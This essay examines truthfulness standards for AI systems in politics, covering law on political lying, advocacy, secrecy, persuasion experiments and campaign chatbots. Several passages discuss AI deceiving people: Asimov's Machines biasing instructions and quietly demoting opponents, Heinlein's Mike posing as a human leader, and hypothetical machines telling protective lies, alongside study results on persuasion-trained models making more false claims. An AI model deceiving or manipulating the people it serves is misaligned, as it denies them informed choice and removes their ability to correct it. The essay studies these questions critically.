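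Experts can't agree on a probability for some questions, and Evans and colleagues give the example of whether minimum wages reduce employment. They suggest treating a confident answer in either direction as negligent and allowing a cautious one that mentions the disagreement. They would even let a machine say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. This leaves room for unpopular views that turn out to be right, but it could also protect insinuations. For example, "I'm not certain, but the candidate may have taken bribes" is suitably cautious but could still ruin the candidate. Evans and colleagues accept that caution may not protect people from a skilled deceiver, and suggest that a machine might also have to state the consensus whenever it disagrees with it.

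Promises are different because the speaker has some control over whether they come true. Evans and colleagues would probably treat a machine's broken promise about its own behaviour as negligent, unless something unexpected made the promise much harder to keep. Suppose a personal delegate tells its owner that it will vote against a bill, but votes for it after the supplier installs a planned update. The supplier knew the update was coming, so the update is a poor excuse. A party's chatbot that says "We will not raise water bills" is promising something it can't control. It would be safer for the chatbot to say that the party has pledged not to raise them, which a voter can check against the manifesto.

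Value judgements fit these definitions least well. Some philosophers think claims like "This bill is unfair" are neither true nor false. If so, a standard of truthfulness doesn't apply to them. The ordinary notion of a lie may not apply either, since on the traditional definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person can't lie by stating something she believes to be neither true nor false. Estlund holds that some such claims are true, but even then, judges who enforced their own view of fairness would be taking sides in politics.

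They could still check the facts in a value judgement. Evans and colleagues would split a statement into separate claims and assess each one. "The bill is unfair because it costs most households money" contains a judgement about fairness and a claim about households, and under the tax bill the second is false. If a machine says that the bill is unfair because one household in ten loses £300, the factual part is true and people can argue about whether that makes the bill unfair. A machine that mentioned only the losers to everyone who asked would also be saying only true things. But if it described the other party's bills by mentioning their winners, it would fail a test of even-handedness, which means treating opposed political positions by the same standards.

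## Whether a machine in politics should be held to a stricter standard than a politician

In Britain and the United States, a candidate doesn't have to meet a standard that forbids negligent falsehoods, even if the party's chatbot does. Both countries mostly leave political falsehoods to voters and opponents, and their rules apply only to particular kinds, usually when the speaker knew that the statement was false.

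### What politicians may say

The *Ministerial Code* expects a British minister who knowingly misleads Parliament to offer to resign, but the Institute for Government, a think tank, points out that nobody can force them to. MPs can also treat deliberate deception as a contempt of Parliament. In June 2023 the Commons Privileges Committee found that Boris Johnson had deliberately misled the House about parties in Downing Street during the pandemic. It would have recommended suspending him for 90 days, but he had already left Parliament.

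That finding came about 18 months after the first of his statements, but an MP who accuses another of lying can face a penalty within minutes. In July 2021, Dawn Butler had to leave the chamber for the rest of the day after saying that Johnson had lied. According to the Institute for Government, the Speaker, Lindsay Hoyle, holds that he "cannot be dragged into arguments about whether a statement is accurate". The Welsh parliament, the Senedd, has a similar convention. Its presiding officer reminded members of it in October 2026 after a Conservative suggested that a Plaid Cymru pledge was an "outright lie", Groves reports in *Tory MS questions if Plaid Cymru election pledge was an 'outright lie'*.

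Outside Parliament, British election law forbids false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, unless the speaker had reasonable grounds to believe them. The Labour MP Phil Woolas lost his seat under this rule in 2010, after his leaflets falsely claimed that his Liberal Democrat opponent had courted extremists. The High Court upheld that result but threw out a finding about another of his claims, that the opponent had broken a promise to live in the constituency. The judges thought this claim concerned the man's politics, not his character. A leaflet can therefore be illegal if it falsely says that an opponent has a criminal conviction, but probably not if it falsely says that he plans to double water bills.

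American courts protect political falsehoods more firmly. Xavier Alvarez, an elected member of a California water board, told a meeting in 2007 that he had won the Medal of Honor, the country's highest military decoration. The claim was false, and a federal law made it a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down that law by six votes to three. Four of the six justices in the majority held that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it is false, and that the usual remedy for a false statement is a true one. They left laws against fraud, perjury and defamation in place.

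Ohio had a law against making false statements about candidates knowingly or with reckless disregard for whether they were true. In 2010 an anti-abortion group, the Susan B. Anthony List, planned billboards accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. The group based the accusation on his vote for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission and threatened the billboard company, which refused to put the message up. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2016, partly because a complaint could tie up a campaign in the last weeks before an election, when a ruling might come too late to help. The two sides also disagreed about how the Act's subsidies worked, so it wasn't clear that the billboard's claim was false.

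Wales may soon have a much broader rule, but it hasn't banned anything yet. Since 27 June 2026, the *Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Act 2026* has required Welsh ministers to prohibit false or misleading statements of fact that people make before or during an election to affect who wins. Ministers can still decide whether to cover misleading statements or only false ones, which speakers and subjects to cover, and whether a speaker must have known the statement was false or misleading, or been reckless about it.

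*When Electoral Lies Become Justiciable* (Barajas-Servin, 2026) explains that no ban exists until ministers make an order and the Senedd approves it. Plaid Cymru, which pressed for the ban, governs with 43 of 96 seats, so it will need other parties' votes. Even a strict order would cover only elections. *Wales is trying to outlaw political lying, without curbing free speech* (Clear, 2026) notes that the bill contained no general ban on lying by politicians in office.

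Barajas-Servin would limit the ban to three things an outsider can check: falsehoods about how to vote, demonstrably false facts in campaign material, and synthetic recordings of candidates. He also wants criminal penalties to depend on what the speaker knew. In 2018, Canada's parliament removed the word "knowingly" from its law on false claims about candidates. An Ontario court then struck the provision down because a person can mean to affect an election without knowing that her claim is false. Parliament later restored the requirement.

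South Australia comes closer to a rule against negligent falsehoods. It bans election advertisements containing statements presented as fact that are materially inaccurate and misleading, and it doesn't require proof that the advertiser knew they were. The ban doesn't cover opinions or predictions.

British officials may soon face stricter rules on honesty than the politicians they serve. MPs unanimously approved the Hillsborough Law in July 2026, and it then went to the House of Lords (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). As introduced, the bill would make it a crime for an official to mislead the public intentionally or recklessly if she knows or ought to know that this is seriously improper (Press Gazette, *Bill could make it illegal for public officials to lie*). But the version that peers debated in February 2026 exempted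 members of both Houses (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*).

### The case for asking more of machines

Evans and colleagues argue that machines should meet higher standards than people because they can tell tailored falsehoods to enormous numbers of people, shame and punishment don't deter them, they have less of a right to lie, and they can follow a strict rule more easily.

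Scale alone is a weak reason for a special rule. A party leader on television also speaks to millions, but everybody hears the same claim and opponents know what to rebut. A chatbot's conversations are private. It could tell water company employees that the party will keep sewage fines low and tell anglers that the party will raise them, and the two groups would have little reason to compare what they were told. A canvasser could do this too, but at 40 doors a day she would need almost seven years to reach 100,000 households. Scale is therefore a good reason for strict rules on private, tailored conversations, but hardly one for a special rule on a machine-written speech that an MP reads out in the Commons.

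A machine's owner can be punished, and so has a reason to be careful. But a liar usually needs other people's help, and a machine removes that restraint. Suppose a party asks 200 canvassers to tell pensioners something false, and each has a 2% chance of going to a newspaper. If they decide independently, there is a 98% chance that at least one will. If three people run a chatbot that tells the same lie, the chance is only 6%. The model could refuse to tell it, but only if its developers had trained it to be stricter than the party wanted.

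The objection about free speech is more serious. A chatbot's owner has an interest in expressing itself, even if the chatbot has none. If the Susan B. Anthony List had made its claim about Driehaus through a chatbot, a rule against that statement would have restricted the group's speech as much as losing the billboards did. Voters also have an interest in hearing what a party wants to tell them. In the United States, this objection might defeat a law outright.

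A defender of the rule can reply that the party loses only one way of making its claim. Its candidate can still make the claim at a rally, where people can challenge her. Evans and colleagues want their standards to apply only to AI systems, not to human speech. But this reply gets weaker as politicians rely more on machines. If AI already drafts about a tenth of the words in parliamentary debates, a rule on every sentence that a machine helped write would cover a good deal of human speech.

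It would be better to base the standard on who is making the statement. An MP who delivers a chatbot's draft is making its claims herself, so the rules for MPs should apply to her. When a chatbot answers a voter directly, usually nobody in the party has read the answer. A strict rule for those answers would limit how the party campaigns, but it wouldn't stop any person from saying what she thinks.

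Telling the truth can end a politician's career. Arandjelovic (2021), in *AI, Democracy, and the Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, says that telling voters they aren't educated enough to judge complex decisions would quickly end any politician's career. A machine has no career, but the party that runs it can lose seats, and it will lose the same votes whether a politician or its chatbot tells voters that a bill costs some households £300 a year.

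A chatbot is easier to check than a politician. A tester can ask it the same question a thousand times, changing the voter's income each time, while no minister would agree to that. Evans and colleagues expect that much of this testing could be automated.

A strict rule could also make machines less useful. Clear reports fears in the Senedd that politicians would avoid contentious subjects rather than risk prosecution. Developers might likewise make a chatbot refuse every question about tax. Voters would then hear fewer falsehoods from it but get less help.

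Someone could accept all of these arguments and still conclude that politicians should meet the same standard as machines. One reason to tolerate politicians' false statements is fear of how a government would use the power to punish them. That fear also applies to rules on machines, but less so as long as people remain free to say what the machines aren't allowed to.

### Arguing for a side

An English barrister may argue for a client she thinks is in the wrong, but she must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court. The argument itself deceives nobody, because everyone there knows she is putting her client's case. A party's chatbot could similarly say "The party's case for this bill is that it will clean up the rivers", even if the same model would criticise the bill when asked for a neutral assessment. But if it said "I've looked at the evidence and I'm convinced", a voter might take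 that for an independent judgement.

Advocates also choose which facts to mention. An advocate for heavy sewage fines will talk about clean rivers before the extra £40 a year on water bills. A rule against misleading truths that covered every such choice would in effect ban advocacy. A more sensible rule would let the machine choose its emphasis but require it to say whom it works for and to answer truthfully when a voter asks what the bill would cost her. This still protects voters less well than court procedure protects a judge, who hears the other side before deciding.

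### Keeping a secret

A machine might negotiate for a government that wants sewage fines to start after 9 hours of discharge a week but would accept 14. If the water companies ask, "Would you accept 14?" and the machine says no, it is lying in the ordinary sense. It can refuse to answer, but this protects the secret only if it would also refuse when the true answer is no. Otherwise, the companies will soon learn that a refusal means yes.

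British chancellors have struggled with questions about devaluation, since speculators can profit if they learn of it early. O'Grady, in *Some politicians want to ban lying*, notes that British politics is more forgiving of statements about such decisions. In 1949 Stafford Cripps repeatedly denied that he would devalue the pound, and then devalued it. In November 1967 an MP asked James Callaghan about a rumoured foreign loan, hours after the cabinet had decided to devalue. Callaghan didn't lie, but he wouldn't deny the rumour, and traders sold pounds heavily. A machine that had refused all such questions for years would have revealed much less by refusing this one.

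Evans and colleagues suggest that truthful machines could broker deals as trusted third parties. The government and the companies would each tell a mediator their real limit in confidence. If the companies need at least 12 hours and the government will accept at most 14, the mediator proposes 13. Neither side has to bluff the other, but each could still gain by lying to the mediator. If the companies claimed to need 13.5 hours, they would get 13.75.

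The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure without an outside subsidy can both remove the temptation to lie about what a deal is worth and complete every deal that would benefit both sides. Truthful machines would help, but people would still have a reason to lie to the machines they instruct.

### A lie that prevents harm

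In April 1980 Jody Powell, President Carter's press secretary, misled a reporter who asked whether the United States would try to rescue its hostages in Iran by force. The mission was days away, and Powell later defended his answer, since the truth could have got soldiers killed.

Plato would allow such lies and many others. In the *Republic*, rulers may lie for the good of the city, much as doctors prescribe drugs, but citizens may not lie to rulers. His "noble lie" tells citizens that they are all children of the same earth, and that a god mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule and iron or bronze into those of farmers and craftsmen. Plato hopes the story will make people care for one another and accept their places. But citizens who take it for fact can't judge whether it is good for them, so they must trust the rulers' wisdom blindly, as they would have to trust a machine that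 told noble lies.

Michael Walzer is less comfortable with deception. In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), he argues that a good politician must sometimes do wrong to prevent something worse, but that it remains wrong. She should feel guilty and, ideally, be punished. A machine is not punished and, as far as anyone knows, feels no guilt. Guilt and punishment make people lie less often, which matters even though the soldiers whom a lie protects may not care how the liar feels.

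Even a small error rate matters a great deal for a machine that talks to millions. Suppose a lie would prevent serious harm in ten of every million conversations, and the machine judges each conversation with 99% accuracy. If it lied whenever it judged a lie justified, it would tell about ten justified lies and 10,000 unjustified ones. A minister meets few such cases and may have to defend her choice afterwards, so it is safer to allow her an exception to the rule against lying. The machine can decline to answer and pass the question on. In some emergencies there won't be time for that, and the rule will do harm.

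In *Truth and Politics* (1967), Hannah Arendt worried less about traditional political lies, which mostly hid particular secrets from enemies, than about modern, organised attempts to rewrite facts that everyone knows, such as Soviet histories that left out Trotsky. She argued that constant lying makes people lose their sense of what is real, rather than believe the lies. She therefore thought politics depends on people who establish facts outside the struggle for power, such as judges, historians and reporters.

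A machine that millions of people consult about the law has more in common with those people than with a candidate, which is a good reason to hold it to a stricter standard. But Arendt also thought truth had a coercive side, because it leaves nothing to debate. That is another reason to keep value judgements out of a strict standard.

### Two machines that deceive for good reasons

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, depicts rulers close to Plato's. Four computers, the Machines, direct the world's economy so well that war and unemployment have disappeared. Stephen Byerley, the politician who may be a robot, now heads the world government. He notices small failures, such as a steel surplus and a delayed canal, and suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are disobeying instructions.

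Susan Calvin works out that the Machines already predict how a manager will depart from an instruction and bias the instruction to compensate. If the right output is 100 tonnes and a manager always cuts the figure by a tenth, his Machine would give him a figure of 111. The Machines also let small failures happen so that members of the society lose important posts, because they calculate that humanity would suffer without the Machines. Calvin thinks they keep this quiet to spare people's feelings.

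A simple ban on lying might not cover the Machines' biased figures or their evasive answer. An order to make 111 tonnes is neither true nor false, though "111 tonnes is the best output" would be false. When someone asks about the failures, a Machine answers that the matter admits of no explanation. This could mean that no explanation exists, which is false, or that the Machine can't permit one, which is true. A ban on misleading people would clearly cover both the figures and the answer.

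If Calvin is right, a few people lose good jobs and everyone else gets peace, which is well worth it. But nobody in the story can confirm that she is right. The evidence would look the same if the Machines were protecting themselves for their own sake. The demoted managers can't appeal, because they don't know that the Machines chose to remove them.

The deception in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) is easier to sympathise with. The Moon is a penal colony run by an unelected Authority, whose main computer, Mike, has become conscious. Mike forecasts that shipping grain to Earth will lead to food riots within years, and joins three people in planning a revolt. He invents its leader, Adam Selene, whom the colonists know as a voice on the telephone and later as a face on a screen. When it becomes awkward that nobody has met Selene, the conspirators announce that he has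 died in the fighting.

When Mike pretends to be a human named Selene, he is lying in the ordinary sense. The rebels had to hide their leader's identity from the Authority, but a pseudonym would have done that. Mike also writes comic verses against the Authority as "Simon Jester", without claiming anything about who or what the writer is. As Selene, he asks more of people, and colonists risk their lives for him partly because they think he is a man who shares their danger. They might well have followed a computer too, but they never got the choice. Mike's human partners could at least have confessed after the war and let the colonists judge them, as Walzer would want.

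### Standards for an adviser, an advocate and a decision-maker

A ban on lies is too weak a standard for any machine in politics, because careless errors can also ruin a bill. A better minimum is to avoid negligent falsehoods, and any further requirements should depend on the machine's role.

| Standard | Adviser to a legislator | Advocate for a party | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lies | Yes, but too weak alone | Yes, but too weak alone | Yes, but too weak alone |
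| No negligent falsehoods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No misleading truths | Yes | Only about whom it works for and in answers to direct questions | Yes |
| Duty to volunteer facts | Facts likely to change her decision | Whom it works for, and corrections of its own errors | Reasons, evidence and known errors |

An adviser should volunteer facts because a legislator often doesn't know what to ask. If she asks whether the "12 consecutive hours" amendment lowers the hourly fine for sewage discharges, the true answer is no, but a good adviser would add that one company would stop paying fines altogether. This duty needs limits, since mentioning every detail of a long bill would make the important one hard to notice. A reasonable test is whether the fact would probably change her vote. A machine will sometimes get this wrong, so she should still be able to ask what it left out.

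The Hillsborough Law is a partial model for this duty. It would require officials to act with candour, transparency and frankness in inquiries and investigations. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* explains that the duty could also bind private contractors, such as a company whose defective software harmed the public. A supplier of government AI might therefore have to volunteer what it knew about a fault. But that disclosure would normally come after the harm, whereas an adviser's duty applies before the vote.

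An AI advocate with a full duty to volunteer facts would have to make its opponents' case as well as its own, and parties would stop using it. The lighter duties in the table are still stricter than those British or American law imposes on the candidate the AI works for. For example, the law allows her to repeat a false figure about a tax bill without checking it, but these duties would not allow the AI to do so.

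A machine that makes binding decisions should meet the strictest standard, because the people affected can't ignore its decisions as they could an advocate's arguments. Even Arandjelovic, who wants to replace democracy, rejects letting non-sentient AI make legislative decisions. In practice, the standard would therefore matter most for decisions under existing laws, such as who gets a benefit or a government contract. Some secrecy is reasonable in these decisions. For example, a benefits office needn't publish exactly how its system detects fraud. But the system should tell a claimant that it is withholding something, and people should decide in advance what it may withhold.

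A chatbot can switch from advocate to adviser within a minute. A party's chatbot is an advocate when it explains why the party supports a tax bill. If a household then gives its income and asks whether the bill would make it better off, it is asking for advice, and the chatbot should either meet an adviser's standard or say plainly that it won't advise.

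## Campaigning: persuasion by chatbots and the accuracy of what they say

A party's chatbot that explains a tax bill is usually also meant to win votes. Whether that is fair depends partly on how it changes voters' minds. It can give them relevant considerations to weigh for themselves, which is persuasion by reasons, or it can manipulate them by getting around their judgement or exploiting a weakness in it.

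A campaign can manipulate people without stating anything false. Suppose a pensioner's messages to a campaign chatbot suggest that she is afraid of burglars. The chatbot tells her about three break-ins on her street, then mentions its party's plan for more police. The break-ins all happened, but over twelve years. One way to spot manipulation is to ask whether the method would still work if the person knew about it. If the pensioner learned that the chatbot had picked burglary because she sounded frightened, and had left out the dates, she would probably feel tricked. If she had instead asked how a tax bill would affect her household, and the chatbot had told her it would cost her £300, learning why it chose that fact wouldn't change her mind.

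Fair persuasion requires accuracy, but voters also need a fair selection of facts and some chance to check them or hear the other side.

### How researchers measured persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments they ran with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. They used 19 language models and 707 political issues, and counted 76,977 participants, some of whom may have taken part more than once.

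Each participant rated her agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained her view. Most participants then chatted with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated their agreement again. They could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the average final rating of people who had such a conversation and that of a control group who did not. If the first group averages 59 and the control group 50, the effect is 9 points. That could happen if everyone moved 9 points or if one person in ten moved 90, so the effect is not the percentage of people who changed sides.

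Conversations with the models were more persuasive than 200-word messages from them, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### What made the models more persuasive

Larger models persuaded people more, but size mattered less than how developers trained and instructed them. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

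Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. One method trained a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, which made almost no difference. The other used a second model, called a reward model, to predict how persuasive each of at least 12 possible replies would be, and sent the one rated highest. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The largest gain from persuasion training in any of their tests was 51%. The training helped the big companies' own models much less.

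A campaign therefore doesn't need a leading company's model or permission. If a campaign runs a model on its own computer, OpenAI can't cut it off, as it could the chatbot that Victor Miller wanted to run Cheyenne.

The researchers also gave the models eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was most effective, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible, as was "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length.

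Tailoring the argument to the listener, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one, though it found no clear benefit from interaction either. These results are mildly reassuring about cases like the pensioner and her burglars. But the models in the British experiments had only about as much information on each person as fits on a form, and a campaign might have much more.

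### Where the accuracy went

To measure how accurate the chatbots were, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and a version with web search rate each one from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages, and their scores matched the automated ones fairly closely (a correlation of 0.84). All 198 messages came from one older model, so this is weaker evidence that the automated scores are reliable for the other models.

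Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But accuracy often fell when persuasiveness rose:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model (downloadable models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating successful conversations (downloadable models) | No clear effect | +4.9 points |
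| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy even more. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under the other instructions, but only 62% of the time when told to focus on facts and evidence. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The researchers then looked at the 500 conversations they expected to be the most persuasive, based on the model, instructions and training used. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. They contained about 22 claims each, with 30% (six or seven) inaccurate. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, with 16% (about one) inaccurate.

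The evidence suggests that lying doesn't make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones didn't persuade people more. The false claims seem to be a by-product of asking a model for many facts, perhaps because it soon runs out of ones it has good grounds for.

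A party could probably have a chatbot that is both persuasive and accurate if it were willing to check the chatbot's claims. Without those checks, the chatbot could produce many negligent falsehoods.

The experiments show much less about elections. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, and they doubt whether many voters would choose to have a long, detailed political argument with a machine. The participants also heard only one side. In a campaign, someone who talks to a chatbot that argues for heavy sewage fines might talk to the water companies' chatbot an hour later, and the two effects could largely cancel out. And people who come to like one of a party's policies may still not vote for the party, for example because they dislike its leader.

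### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied something closer to a real choice in a paper published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 American presidential election, they paired 2,306 citizens with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful and factual, and participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

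Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that conversations with chatbots lasting about six minutes moved people two or three points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots mostly won over people who had opposed their candidate, and they did better when discussing policy than personality. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that in policy conversations, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters by nearly 4 points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by 2.3.

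Opinions about candidates seem harder to shift than opinions about less familiar questions. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects were above ten points. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. But a six-minute conversation is a lot to ask of someone, and an advert can reach people who would never agree to one.

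The researchers ran the same kind of experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, despite the instruction to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suspect an imbalance in the models' knowledge. Alternatively, a model asked to make a candidate's case may repeat what his supporters have written, including their mistakes. Either way, a regulator who checked only that a company gave both sides' chatbots the same instructions would miss the difference in accuracy.

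### AI against champion debaters

People also persuade each other, often with dubious facts, so it is useful to know whether AI systems are more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners, who weren't told whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

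The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
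|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

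The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly their reply length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The experiment's rules somewhat exaggerated the AI's natural advantage, because people couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

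Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several explanations for why 37 claims would persuade people more than 12, but their data can't separate them. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases, people are responding to reasons. But they might also take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. This kind of persuasion would stop working if people were told how it works, because a model can produce 37 claims for almost any position, so the number isn't evidence of a strong case.

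Listeners were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were linked just as strongly as accurate ones to listeners feeling that they had learned a lot. Nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so a careful voter can do little except distrust all of them.

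A party that wanted to persuade fairly could limit its chatbot to a human pace. In the experiment, the slower AI was about four points less persuasive but still matched champion debaters. A rival whose chatbot ran at full speed would have an advantage, so parties seem unlikely to do this voluntarily.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Conversations in the last two weeks of a campaign should therefore matter much more than those in the spring, and they leave opponents the least time to correct what a chatbot said.

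In the fourth experiment, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15p more on average than those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. This shows that the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, though it isn't direct evidence about voting, because a vote costs nothing.

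### How people feel about being canvassed by a machine

Participants in these experiments had already agreed to a conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain what they thought of being approached. Each respondent read about a campaign that planned to contact people about an issue the respondent cared about. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and in whether a human or a chatbot would contact people.

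People in both countries found the chatbot's approach less acceptable and less beneficial than a human's, and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were keener to avoid its campaigns in future. Open attempts to persuade people drew similar disapproval, even when a human made them. Willingness to take part was the only measure on which the chatbot didn't consistently do worse. This is odd, because the same researchers had found that people were less willing to join a public discussion run by AI.

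As in that earlier study, people were reacting only to a description. Still, a campaign that admits to using AI may lose trust. The admission also doesn't seem to protect voters much, because the participants in the *Nature* study knew they were talking to a machine with a candidate to promote, and their views still shifted.

### Text-message agents in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI to text voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. According to KIOS's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms*, a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. The AI draws on speeches, press releases and a website supplied by the campaign. Tom Carroll, the founder of the vendor Convos, told CBS News that the AI will discuss only that material. This should prevent some fabrications, but the AI could still repeat any false claims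 in the campaign's material.

The known figures for scale come from the companies and campaigns. Convos said it had worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, reported over 3 million texts and 35,000 conversations. Its claims about how long people stay in those conversations are less clear. Its partner Marty Santalucia told CBS that 10% to 20% of those who reply continue for at least an hour, but KIOS gives the same percentages for people who exchange ten or more texts, which could take five minutes.

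Most people ignore the messages. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations. If each conversation had moved a voter by 3 points, as in the *Nature* study, the average movement among everyone he texted would have been about 0.05 points, far less than in the laboratory. Vector's figures imply an even lower rate. A campaign could still gain from this if the texts are cheap and the race is close.

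Vector trains its agents in deep canvassing, which was one of the less effective methods in the 2025 experiments. It may work better in an hour-long conversation than in a nine-minute one. Campaigns may also find it more useful for learning about voters than for persuading them. Convos's system scores each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100, and campaigns can read the conversations.

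Santalucia described a woman who, after more than half an hour with an agent, told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism. She wrote that she had never told anyone before and had "decided to let somebody in". The agent had told her at the start that it was a digital assistant, and nothing in his account suggests that it said anything false. But Santalucia was watching the exchange live. If she thought she was confiding only in a machine, the campaign got her confidence through a mistake it could have corrected, and a fact-check of the transcript would not catch this.

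Parsi used the information better. He says his campaign told people at the start that they were texting a chatbot. He then phoned voters the system had marked as strongly opposed to him, along with everyone who had objected to the tool. They could question him directly, and he could find out whether the chatbot had represented him properly.

Some competitors won't sell the technology. Josh Justice, who runs an ordinary texting company, told KIOS that he considers it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win worries that people could get a chatbot to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both have a commercial reason to object, but the risk Rifkin describes is real, and one campaign deliberately brought about something similar.

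### A chatbot that mocked a rival

In the summer of 2026, Scott Wiener's campaign for a San Francisco seat in Congress launched a chatbot that parodied his opponent, Connie Chan. It called itself the first AI trained to say no to everything. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to replace Pelosi enters the AI group chat* reports that when a reporter typed "housing", the chatbot replied that it was "fine with exploding rents and mass displacement", then listed examples such as Chan's opposition to one of Wiener's housing laws. The campaign spent $5,000 on the chatbot and another $20,000 on two billboards.

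Parody isn't lying, because the speaker doesn't expect to be taken literally. A note on the site also said that Wiener's campaign had paid for it, and few people could have thought that Chan had really confessed to liking high rents. But the joke was mixed with claims about her record that readers were meant to believe. A voter who didn't already know that record would have had trouble telling those claims from the exaggeration.

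The campaign also could not check all of the chatbot's answers in advance, as it could with a cartoon, because users could ask it anything. Chan was born in Hong Kong, and when somebody asked the chatbot whether it was "from China", it joked that its origins were classified under a series of committee reviews. Wiener's campaign said that the system was designed to ignore malicious questions and change the subject, but the chatbot made the joke before changing the subject.

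Nancy Pelosi, who was giving up the seat and had endorsed Chan, called the chatbot a gross misuse of technology. Wiener defended it on a Thursday evening and took it offline the next day, admitting that it had "missed the mark". Public embarrassment got the chatbot removed quickly because it was on a website, where Chan's supporters could test it and share screenshots. Embarrassment would be much less effective against an agent that mocked a rival in private texts.

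### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Many voters consult a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which does not officially promote any candidate. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, reports that nearly 5% of British voters had used one to help decide their vote before the local elections of May 2026. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so in October 2025. CARE (2026), a Christian charity, cites an AI Security Institute figure of 13% of eligible voters at Britain's 2024 general election. The surveys may have counted different uses, such as asking what a party stands for or asking whom to choose.

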